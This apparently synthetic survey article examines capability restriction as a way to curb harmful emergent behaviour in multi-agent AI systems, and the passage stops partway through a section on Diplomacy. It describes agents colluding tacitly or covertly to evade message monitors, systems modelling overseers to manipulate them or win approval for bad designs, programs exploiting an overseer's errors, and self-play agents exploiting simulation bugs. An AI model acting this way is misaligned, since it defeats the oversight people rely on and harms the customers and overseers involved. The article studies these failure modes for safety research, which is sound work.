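# Restricting AI agents' cognitive abilities to limit emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems

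## What can be withheld from an agent, and what counts as emergent behaviour

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. One example is a pricing program that reads competitors' prices every hour and then sets its own. Another is a language-model agent, a large language model running in a loop with instructions, tools and usually a memory. Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. Such systems sometimes show emergent behaviour, a pattern in the group that nobody programmed or instructed any agent to produce.

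Some of these patterns do harm. One proposed way to prevent them is capability restriction, in which designers withhold an ability or a body of knowledge from the agents. An agent that cannot remember a rival's last move cannot punish the rival for it, and an agent that does not know how people think will have trouble manipulating them. It is less clear whether restriction works for groups, because a group pattern may require much less of each member than its complexity suggests.

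*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as something that pursues a goal under constraints of information, resources, authority and time, and treats managing those constraints as part of the agent's computation. Capability restriction deliberately adds another constraint. On this description, the agent may work around it, for instance by spending money or using more computing time to make up for information it lacks.

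### Emergence as a gap between two specifications

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence in terms that a safety engineer can use. They start from a designer who has a global specification in mind, a statement of how the whole system should behave. Call it G. The designer usually cannot hand G to the individual agents. Each agent sees only its own part of the world, and joint actions have such tangled effects that nobody can work backwards from the desired outcome to the right action for each agent. So the designer writes a local specification for every agent, in practice a reward and a set of observations. Call these L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ. The system that the designer has actually specified is

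L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ

which holds when every agent meets its own local specification. Emergence, for Altmann and colleagues, is behaviour that satisfies this conjunction and still violates G. No agent has malfunctioned. Training adds an error of its own, since a trained agent tends to meet its local specification only most of the time, but they trace emergence mainly to the earlier step, where the designer splits G into pieces.

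They demonstrate the gap in two small grid worlds, each with two agents that lose 1 point for every step and gain 50 for reaching a target. In one world, the agents must collect coins. The left-hand agent is equally far from two coins, so its choice between them is effectively random. If it heads for the one on the right, the other agent gets there first and keeps reaching the next coin first, so the left-hand agent collects nothing. In the example they show, the round takes 20 steps. In the other world, the agents must pass through a single doorway in opposite directions. Both take the shortest path, arrive at the same moment, and block each other until the run ends at its limit of 30 steps.

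These agents had no knowledge of each other. The researchers built some as route planners and trained others by trial and error, in every case alone, as if they came from different vendors. This ignorance caused the unwanted behaviour. The researchers repaired the learning agents in the coin world by giving them some knowledge of each other, so that a coin counted as further away if the other agent stood on the path to it. They left the planners ignorant and changed the step costs so that the left-hand agent went up instead of right. Across 20 random coin layouts, 15 of which had produced the unwanted behaviour, the repairs saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, the learning agents needed 13 steps after the repair and the planners 16.8. The evidence is modest because the experiments used only two agents on tiny grids, the people who designed the repairs had already seen the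 failure, and only six of ten training runs converged in the doorway task. Still, it is enough to show that keeping agents ignorant of one another can create emergent behaviour as well as prevent it.

The definition is weak because it depends on someone knowing the global specification, G, and Altmann and colleagues concede that designers may not know it accurately. The problem is worse between rival firms, since each firm specifies its own agent and nobody specifies the market. G then has to come from outside, from competition law or the interests of customers, and people will disagree about it.

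### Collusion, with and without messages

Blocking a doorway and fixing a price are both emergent in this sense, but they call for nearly opposite remedies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and what the designers intended. Failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as price fixing in a market. Blocking the doorway is miscoordination, whereas most proposals to restrict agents' abilities aim to prevent collusion or manipulation.

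Emergence can also go beyond behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, covers emergent goals and capabilities that no individual agent has. A restriction applied to each agent separately could miss these.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved and breaks a rule or harms the people they serve. It is explicit when the agents openly discuss a common strategy. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and make no agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how each agent instead reads the others' prices or bids and independently settles on competing less hard. The same framework adds a covert form, in which agents hide signals in word choice, timing or the size of a bid. It warns anyone who monitors messages that training agents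 to avoid detection on an open channel gives them a reason to develop less visible ways to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that the boundary between these forms may be hard to draw at all with AI systems, because they can communicate through channels that people do not read.

### What designers withhold, and when

Restrictions differ in what they take away. Four targets recur:

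- memory, such as the record of past rounds or conversations;
- knowledge, for example of human psychology or of the fact that other agents exist;
- reasoning, such as working out what another agent will do next;
- communication, the means of sending and receiving messages.

They differ just as much in timing, and the timing largely decides how a restriction can fail.

| When | What the designers do | Example | How it may fail |
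|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Keep the material out of training | A system that trains on no text by or about people | The agent infers the missing facts from what remains |
| Removed after training | Alter the trained model to erase something | Erasing a model's knowledge of one subject | Traces survive, or further training brings the knowledge back |
| Withheld at run time | Keep it out of reach while the agent works | Wiping the memory between rounds | The surroundings carry the same information |
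| Forbidden by instruction | Tell the agent not to use it | An order not to consider what rivals will do | The ability is intact and the agent uses it anyway |

The items in the table can also be divided into abilities, which belong to the agent, and affordances, which are actions that its surroundings permit. For example, an administrator can remove an affordance by closing an agent's e-mail account, without reducing the agent's ability to write persuasive messages. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which concerns the documented arguments that developers give for a system's safety, makes a similar distinction. It separates control-based claims, which rest on design choices such as disabling a tool or a network connection, from intrinsic claims, which rest on what the system supposedly cannot or will not do.

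The second group mixes inability with refusal, which are better kept separate because a system that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Claims about knowledge also need care. One sample claim is that a system cannot "retrieve or deduce" anything outside an approved knowledge base. Restricting access can block retrieval, but blocking deduction would require controlling what the system can infer from everything it has already seen, which no firewall does.

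Memory can be an affordance or part of the model itself. A language-model agent often keeps its memory in a file that the surrounding software supplies. Deleting that file removes an affordance but doesn't erase what the model learned in training.

### From stunting to artificial stupidity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a well-known source of the idea of making AI safer by making it less able. Bostrom used "stunting" to mean slowing an AI's hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing the data it can process. He distinguished this from "boxing", which limits the channels through which an AI takes in information and acts on the world. Boxing restricts an AI's affordances, while stunting mostly restricts its abilities. John Danaher points out in a summary of the chapter for the technology-ethics institute IEET that the two overlap where data are concerned.

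Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, since too much of it turns the system into one more piece of dumb software, but if the stunting is too mild, the system overcomes it. He was no more confident about withholding data. If a system were given only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, those facts might have unforeseen implications for other fields, or the system might work out a good deal by deduction alone.

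In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) listed specifications for stunting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. They proposed human limits as the ceiling because, they argued, an AGI no more capable than an average person could not escape human control. "Artificial stupidity" was already a name for the deliberate mistakes that programmers give to chatbots and video-game opponents to make them seem human or beatable, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy applied it to limiting AGI for safety.

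Their hardware limits match estimates of the human brain or fall well below them. They put human long-term storage at no more than 10¹⁵ bits but recommended far less for an AGI, citing Alan Turing's guess that 10⁷ bits, a little over a megabyte, might be enough to pass for human in conversation. They called anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because compressed English Wikipedia took up about 12 and a system that could store it would always have an encyclopedia available. They limited working memory to two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, drawing on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind. They also proposed an artificial delay of 100 milliseconds for perceiving a complex image, and a decision time that grows in proportion to the uncertainty among the options, as it does in people. They considered a cap on operations per second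 insufficient, since the brain may be an inefficient design and a better one could do more with the same number.

On the software side, Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted a ban on self-modification and a set of 14 human biases, each justified in about a line. They expected the planning fallacy to spoil any plan for a takeover and status quo bias to make inaction attractive. The spotlight effect, people's habit of overestimating how closely others watch them, would make an AGI behave much the same with or without supervision. The bandwagon effect would lead it to adopt its group's values. They tested none of this, and they warned that some of the biases produce irrational behaviour. They also conceded that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent, and that the design assumes AGI will come from neural networks that imitate the brain.

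*Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) restates the hardware limits but leaves out the biases. Both papers quote Bostrom's category of "collective superintelligence", a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind, but neither sets a limit on it.

That omission matters for groups. People have the memory, speed and biases on the list, and they still form cartels. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that nobody can verify whether executives coordinate through strategic reasoning or through habits learned from experience, which is why enforcement against tacit collusion targets their conduct. If habit is enough, capping agents at the human level does not reduce collusion. Some of the biases might even encourage it. An agent with a strong bandwagon effect, working mostly among other agents, would copy what they do, and status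 quo bias would help keep a high price high. The cap is still useful, since a group of human-level agents is presumably easier to oversee than a group of superhuman ones. But it was meant as a defence against one overwhelming mind, and it gives little reason to expect that several ordinary ones will fail to cooperate.

### How little lasting cooperation requires

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a precise example of this. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are the usual textbook ones, with player A's listed first in each pair.

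| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the game is played once, A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A repeated game, in which the same players meet again and again and can respond to the past, changes the calculation. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. Suppose there is no round that the players know to be the last, and that both follow a rule of permanent punishment: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns

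3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects earns 5 at once and 1 in every round after that, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the best payoff and the payoff under punishment. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth more than defection (30 against 14), but at δ = 0.3 it is worth less (about 4.3 against 5.4). No punishment can bring the threshold below 0.5, because a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who defect in every round are also in a stable position, however patient they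 are.

For two sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Customers lose when the sellers cooperate. The same payoff calculation describes tacit collusion, whether the sellers are people, pricing software or language-model agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that tacit collusion emerged between two language-model sellers with patient objectives.

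Players can follow the rule of permanent punishment without sending messages or having a theory of each other's minds. They only have to observe what the other did and remember whether anyone has defected yet, which even players with very limited memory can do. Discovering the rule may also require reasoning or a long period of trial and error.

Patience is the more vulnerable ingredient. Bostrom's chapter describes a scheme, separate from stunting, that would reduce it by giving the AI reward tokens, the first worth 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever get, the second worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Each token is then worth a hundredth of the one before. With one token per round, that amounts to a discount factor of 0.01, far too low for cooperation in the game above. Bostrom meant the scheme to discourage a single AI from long-range plots, and he doubted it would be reliable even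 for that, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people handing out the tokens.

### Four questions for every case

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on an ability by removing the ability, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. They can sometimes predict the result from theory. If remembering one fact is enough to sustain a punishment, they should not expect collusion that depends on that punishment to end when an agent's memory is cut from a thousand rounds to ten.

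In Turing's thought experiment, a machine passes for human by deliberately getting sums wrong, though it can still do them correctly. Much of what is called artificial stupidity likewise hides an ability that remains available. An agent that has stopped showing a skill after being told to stop or trained to refuse may also still have it.

An agent may be able to replace a withheld ability with something else in the system, such as a file, a tool, another agent or a visible price. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed hiding all program code from an AI so that it could never rewrite itself. Another replied that an AI with no access to its own code might still build a stronger intelligence inside its data. Neither had a system to test, but many later disputes have followed a similar pattern.

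Restricting agents' abilities can prevent useful work, and Bostrom's dilemma takes a specific form in groups. Hammond and colleagues list communication and the modelling of other agents among the promising remedies for miscoordination, but a designer worried about collusion would remove these same abilities. *Superintelligence 13* also notes that a developer who restrains an AI may see it overtaken by one that a less careful developer has left unrestrained.

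## Proposals to withhold knowledge of people

Stunting reduces a system's abilities in general. A narrower proposal is to withhold only knowledge of people. Such a system might prove a theorem or design a turbine as well as any other, but it would lack a human model, which is an internal representation of how people think, judge or react.

In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for this approach. Kumar was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers wanted AI systems to learn them from what people say, do and approve of, which would give the systems a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim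 their arguments were decisive, but they wanted some researchers to work on safe AGI without human models, alongside the work that relied on them.

### The case against human models

The argument starts from a distinction between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after reading it. A model of humans captures the procedures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a poor guide once someone optimises for it, and approval is such a measure.

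Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They first run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, using data from increasingly strange invented cities. Each time it returns a reasonable-looking design, supported by arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it has a human model. If it has none, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. But an AGI with a human model may have found a design suited to winning approval, and the engineers have only their own judgement to check it with.

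Suppose, for example, that half of all candidate designs are good and every good design passes inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, the chance that a passing design is good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system knows the engineers well enough to get eight bad designs in ten past them, the chance falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, even though the inspection is the same. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student studying past tests instead of the material.

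Leaving out the human model does not completely remove the problem. When engineers repeatedly reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they select for designs that pass their checks, including any whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against the engineers' judgement while it runs.

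Programming errors are another reason to keep the system ignorant of people. A team may have a sound theory of safe AGI and still implement it badly, so every system close to the intended design needs to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is an objective with its sign flipped. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, and it would have exactly the information it needs to bring about the worst outcomes.

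Knowledge of people can also help a system manipulate them. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict what mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. This makes it easier to hide its activity or persuade them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a small design change would be enough to turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

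Even a system that works as intended may attract threats. If it accurately represents the things people value and acts to protect them, another actor can gain by threatening those things, much as a kidnapper profits from a parent's love for a child.

Human models may also contain agents that nobody intended. One way to predict how people pursue goals is to search for something that reasons as they do, and the search may find a subsystem with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the added risk to be small. A related worry, which Bostrom called mind crime, is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences and the system could mistreat it.

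### What an ignorant system could be used for

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise a problem with their transit example, which they call implicit human models. People will ride the trains, so even the statement of the task contains information about them, and a planner that knew nothing about when and where people travel would plan badly. The problem also affects more abstract work, since a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever designed it.

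They also concede that such a system may be hard to use for anything that matters. Even if it has mastered theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, somebody still has to turn that into a better future, and the system has no information about which futures are better. People usually tell a machine what to do by writing an explicit objective, but they leave out things they care about. A machine that understands people could fill in the gaps. If the system has no human model, people must write the specification themselves or get it from another system that does not model them either.

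Competition also makes it harder to withhold knowledge of people, because modelling them may be the best way to perform well on many tasks, particularly those that require a machine to reproduce some part of human thinking. That part may itself contain a lot of information about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all, and that developers should choose between the two early. They expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Language models learn from human text, and filtering that text is a milder way to withhold knowledge of a subject.

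### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four questions. Two concern alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend, and two concern whether anyone would use the result.

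| Criterion | Question | Hubinger's answer for STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really pursued its training objective? | Probably not, for the most capable models |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that pursues that objective? | Unclear, because the sandbox alone does not ensure it |
| Training competitiveness | Can a leading team afford this training without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard these problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
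| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | One of the largest doubts, since the system is confined to technical work |

Hubinger argued that even a system that only does physics might fail at outer alignment. The best possible problem-solver would probably adopt goals that help with nearly any problem, such as acquiring resources, and those goals could put it at odds with people. He hoped that the developers could prevent this in practice, and that the absence of human models would make doing so easier.

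A model that reasons only about technical problems might still build another model as part of a solution, and the new model might reason about things outside the sandbox. Hubinger saw two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such processes but ensure that they are myopic, meaning that they evaluate each output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. He thought either condition might be easier to enforce in a system that does not model people, because modelling an agent tends to make a system more like an agent.

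Hubinger was less pessimistic about performance than the table may suggest. Protein folding and nanotechnology are technical problems, and solving them could cure major illnesses and be worth more than anything else advanced AI might do. But a STEM AI's safety comes from never considering people or what they want, so developers could not use it to help align later systems, which was possible with every other proposal on his list. It might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggested directing the system towards technologies that could help with alignment indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure how far that would work.

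### An alarm for thoughts about minds

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models, which he explained in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. If a system has no legitimate reason to model people, any sign of a human model shows overseers that something has gone wrong. If it does have legitimate reasons, overseers have to tell legitimate reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that with a superintelligent system. He thought it was just about possible to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, perhaps after 20 years of serious work.

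Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described such a system in 2022 in reply to the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who had argued that designers can stop several powerful AI systems from colluding. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build a single AGI that works only on one application of nanotechnology. The system would start with no knowledge of AGI design, its programmers or any other mind, human or artificial. Because it might still work these things out for itself, its builders would add an alarm that went off if it began to reason about minds at all.

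Yudkowsky argued that the builders should treat the alarm as proof that their basic safety assumptions had failed and abandon that line of research. If they only interrupted the offending train of thought and carried on, sooner or later one would escape detection. As a rough illustration, if a detector catches 95% of such episodes, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even so, Yudkowsky called the design doomed. He claimed only that it gave better odds than having AI systems spy on one another, since those systems would have to think about minds and deception all the time.

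One participant in the same exchange questioned how anyone could know that the required technology could be designed without thinking about minds. Another argued that even a superintelligence could not skip the laboratory work, because published results come from different laboratories with different equipment and do not contain enough information to simulate the rest. This matters for the alarm because a long experimental programme with human technicians would keep giving the system evidence about people.

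### Oversight and other leaks

Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models also rules out much of human oversight. If people supervise how a system reasons, the system is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them. In their conversation, he and Garrabrant traced this problem to the kind of feedback people give. Feedback on results, such as whether a proof is valid, can be almost independent of people. Feedback on the process shows what people consider good reasoning, and there may be no neutral way to give it. Shah had begun by arguing that the task determines how much a system models people, but he changed his mind on this point. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people tenfold for a physics system, though he admitted to making up the number. For a sales or marketing system it would add perhaps 1%, since the task already involves so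 much information about people.

Without process feedback, developers would have to let the system discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and it might arrive at methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk, but replied that alien reasoning is a different kind of danger from reasoning too close to manipulation, and that researchers should study both while nobody knows which is worse.

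Shah still preferred oversight, such as iterated amplification, in which people use an AI to help them break hard questions into easier ones, and the AI then learns to imitate the combined result. He considered a plan based on it more than a hundred times as likely to work as one based on STEM AI. He also thought that withholding knowledge of people would offer less protection as systems became more capable. A somewhat superhuman physics system that knew nothing about people probably could not trick them, but a far more capable one with goals might study the outside world to get more resources and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, however it was trained.

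Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a narrower problem in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. An AI trained with human feedback to answer questions may learn to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say. He called the second behaviour the instrumental policy and feared that it might be easier to learn. If developers hid enough about people and the training process, predicting people's answers would become harder, and the AI might learn to answer honestly instead.

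Christiano doubted that enough information about people could be hidden. Human artefacts reveal how their makers reason and which concepts they find natural, so an AI that observes the world will learn some things that help it predict people. A moderate leak might do no harm, but it would make him uncomfortable. The question-and-answer training also leaks information, because the answers alone are enough to infer how people see the world. He also compared the plan to "security through obscurity", which means relying on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Security engineers distrust this practice. The hidden facts stay the same while the AI gets better at working them out. He granted that hiding information defeats his particular arguments for expecting the instrumental policy, and he was willing to return to the idea if other approaches failed.

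In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed to ideas for making an AI forget a subject however often the AI encountered it. The reply describes these designs as a contest in which a second program, the adversary, tries to extract the forbidden facts from the AI's internal states, and training adjusts the AI until the adversary fails. This test works only if the adversary does not already know the facts. Developers can easily ensure that for a secret number by repeating the training with other numbers, but they cannot repeat it in many worlds with different kinds of people. An adversary trained to answer questions about people will learn the facts itself, and if developers keep it weak to prevent that, the AI may be able to disguise what it knows.

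### Throttling what a system can work out

Even without leaks, a system with enough computing power could deduce a great deal about people from very little data. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, proposes limiting such deduction by rationing logical information, the knowledge that an agent gains by computing instead of observing. Its author found many flaws in the idea, and most of the post explains why it fails.

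The set-up has an agent, a person who approves or rejects the agent's plans, and an overseer program that predicts at least as well as the agent can. Let H stand for the person's responses, and K for the stored results of all computations so far. Whenever the agent wants to run a computation X, the overseer compares two predictions:

P(H | K) and P(H | K ∪ {X = x}).

Before running a computation X, the overseer compares two predictions about a person. It bases one on the stored knowledge K, and the other on K plus the knowledge that X has the result x. If the new result would make the overseer much more certain about the person, it refuses to run X. Otherwise, X runs and the result is added to K.

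The safety argument relies on the overseer being a better predictor than the agent. If the agent could predict the person well from K, the overseer could too, and would be nearly certain of the person's responses. But the overseer has refused every computation that would make it nearly certain, so the agent cannot predict the person well. The agent can still think without restriction about problems such as finding a cure for cancer.

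One weakness is that an overseer that could already predict the person perfectly would find no result informative and would approve everything. Refusals also leak information, because the agent can infer from a refusal that X bears on the person. As K grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time to think, it may discover that results it approved long ago, which the agent already has, were informative.

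Another failure occurs when the overseer measures total uncertainty about a person's response instead of uncertainty about the verdict. Suppose the person either accepts a plan or rejects it with an explanation. At first the overseer thinks acceptance and rejection are equally likely, with two equally likely explanations for rejection, so its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. After the computation it is 90% sure of rejection but thinks four explanations are equally likely, so its uncertainty is about 2.3 bits. Because total uncertainty has risen, the overseer approves, even though the agent has learned nearly all it wanted to know about the verdict.

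A computation may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the person. If X is a superintelligent program, it can pass the test, look for errors in the overseer's predictions, and exploit those errors to get further computations approved.

Even with these faults repaired, the restriction would conflict with usefulness. To find a plan that people would want, an agent has to look for one that H, the approver, would accept, and what H would accept is information about H. A strict overseer would forbid that search. It might even forbid a better method of inverting matrices, since that helps with predicting people as well as with nearly everything else. Keeping an agent ignorant of people also doesn't prevent all harm to them. A simple learning program with plenty of behavioural data might find manipulative tactics without a detailed model of a person, and an agent that obtained powerful weapons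 could do enormous damage without knowing any psychology.

### When there are several agents

These proposals mostly concern one powerful system and the people who oversee it, and they apply unevenly to groups of agents. The argument about independent audits applies well. If people judge the joint work of several agents, a human model in any one agent makes those people's approval weaker evidence. The same is true of an AI auditor, since an agent that can predict the auditor can tailor its work to it, but withholding knowledge of people does not prevent this. Manipulation also requires only one agent with a human model, and the argument about threats already assumes a second actor.

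Collusion depends much less on knowledge of people, because two sellers can follow the rule of permanent punishment without understanding psychology. They need to know roughly how much they will sell at each price, which is a fact about people, but they can get it from sales figures. Withholding knowledge of people might even produce groups of agents that are loyal only to their own members. Hubinger raised this concern about a different plan, which would train agents together in a world that rewards cooperation, with a hide-and-seek game as an early example. Such agents might cooperate with each other but not with people, much as people might not cooperate with very different aliens.

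Knowledge is also harder to withhold from a group of agents. Hubinger's worry about a model that builds another model also applies to an agent that can consult another agent, and whatever a customer-service agent writes to a design agent is indirectly a human artefact. Checking each agent separately may completely miss what they could learn from each other. In an extreme case, a single bit b records whether an overseer would approve a certain plan. One agent holds a random bit r, and another holds b ⊕ r, which is 1 if b and r differ and 0 if they match. Each agent's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so a throttle on either agent alone would detect no information about the overseer. Once either agent sends its bit to the other, the receiver can work out b. Real evidence would rarely divide so neatly, but the example shows that the limit has to apply to everything the agents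 know together.

Yudkowsky's alarm comes closest to a restriction on groups of agents because it covers artificial minds as well as human ones, but he meant it for a system working alone. An agent that negotiates or competes with others has to respond to them, and if it does so by reasoning about them, the alarm would go off in normal use. An audience member raised the same difficulty with Garrabrant and Shah by asking about reasoning about agents in general rather than people in particular. Garrabrant found this less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and Shah would have forbidden it. Garrabrant was unsure, though, whether a system could do anything very powerful without it.

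## Agents trained without human data

Self-play is a partial test of what agents do when they know nothing about people. A program learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself, given the rules and a score but no record of how people play. The test is partial because people still write the rules and decide what earns points, and because games are much simpler than the work a STEM AI would do.

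### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a self-play experiment at OpenAI in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Each round lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, each hider gained 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. An agent lost 10 points if it went too far outside the 18-metre-wide square play area. Agents earned no points for touching boxes or ramps.

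An agent could move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that only its own team could unlock them. It saw objects and other agents only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked the view. Another 30 sensors measured distances all around it. It could not send messages. The agents ran copies of one trained network, but each acted on its own observations and memory.

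Six strategies emerged in turn, each a response to what the other team had learned.

| Strategy | What the agents did | Rounds of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in | About 100 million |
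| Ramp defence | Hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | More than 380 million |

Baker and colleagues call this process an autocurriculum, because the competing agents keep setting each other new tasks. Teammates also learned to divide the work. When defending against box surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. In a simpler version with one fixed room, one hider pulled the ramp inside while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over.

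### Strategies the designers had not foreseen

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. Box surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore carry the box along as it moved.

The technology publisher Packt repeated OpenAI's list of other exploits. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its simulation supported some of these strategies. In all these cases the agents were pursuing the score that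 their designers had given them, which required no knowledge of people.

In a variant of the game, two seekers earned points by collecting food, and three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box for the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

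The researchers also tested a penalty for hiders that went near the outer walls. It delayed the trap but did not prevent it. The trap appeared after about 35 billion training samples with no penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In that last version, the hiders carried out the strategy differently, staying near the centre and using a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

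Other changes did hold strategies back in the researchers' training runs. During training, a second network estimated how well an agent would do from each position, using information about the whole game, including what the walls hid. When the researchers limited this network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use. Making the surroundings less varied also reduced the number of stages. Only the first two appeared when there was one agent per team, no walls, and the same boxes and starting positions every time. None of these changes involved knowledge of people, which the agents had never had.

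Most of the strategies are easy to understand, even though the agents had never seen a person build a fort. Boxes and ramps work in the simulation much as they do in the real world, which limits the number of good ways to use them. Strategies may be harder to recognise where success depends on players following the same convention, because many different conventions would work equally well.

### Diplomacy from scratch

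The board game Diplomacy depends heavily on such arrangements. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can attack a neighbouring province or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player, and winning almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players cannot negotiate and can signal their intentions only through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, a player with Cᵢ centres scores

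Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

For example, three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or about 14.3%.

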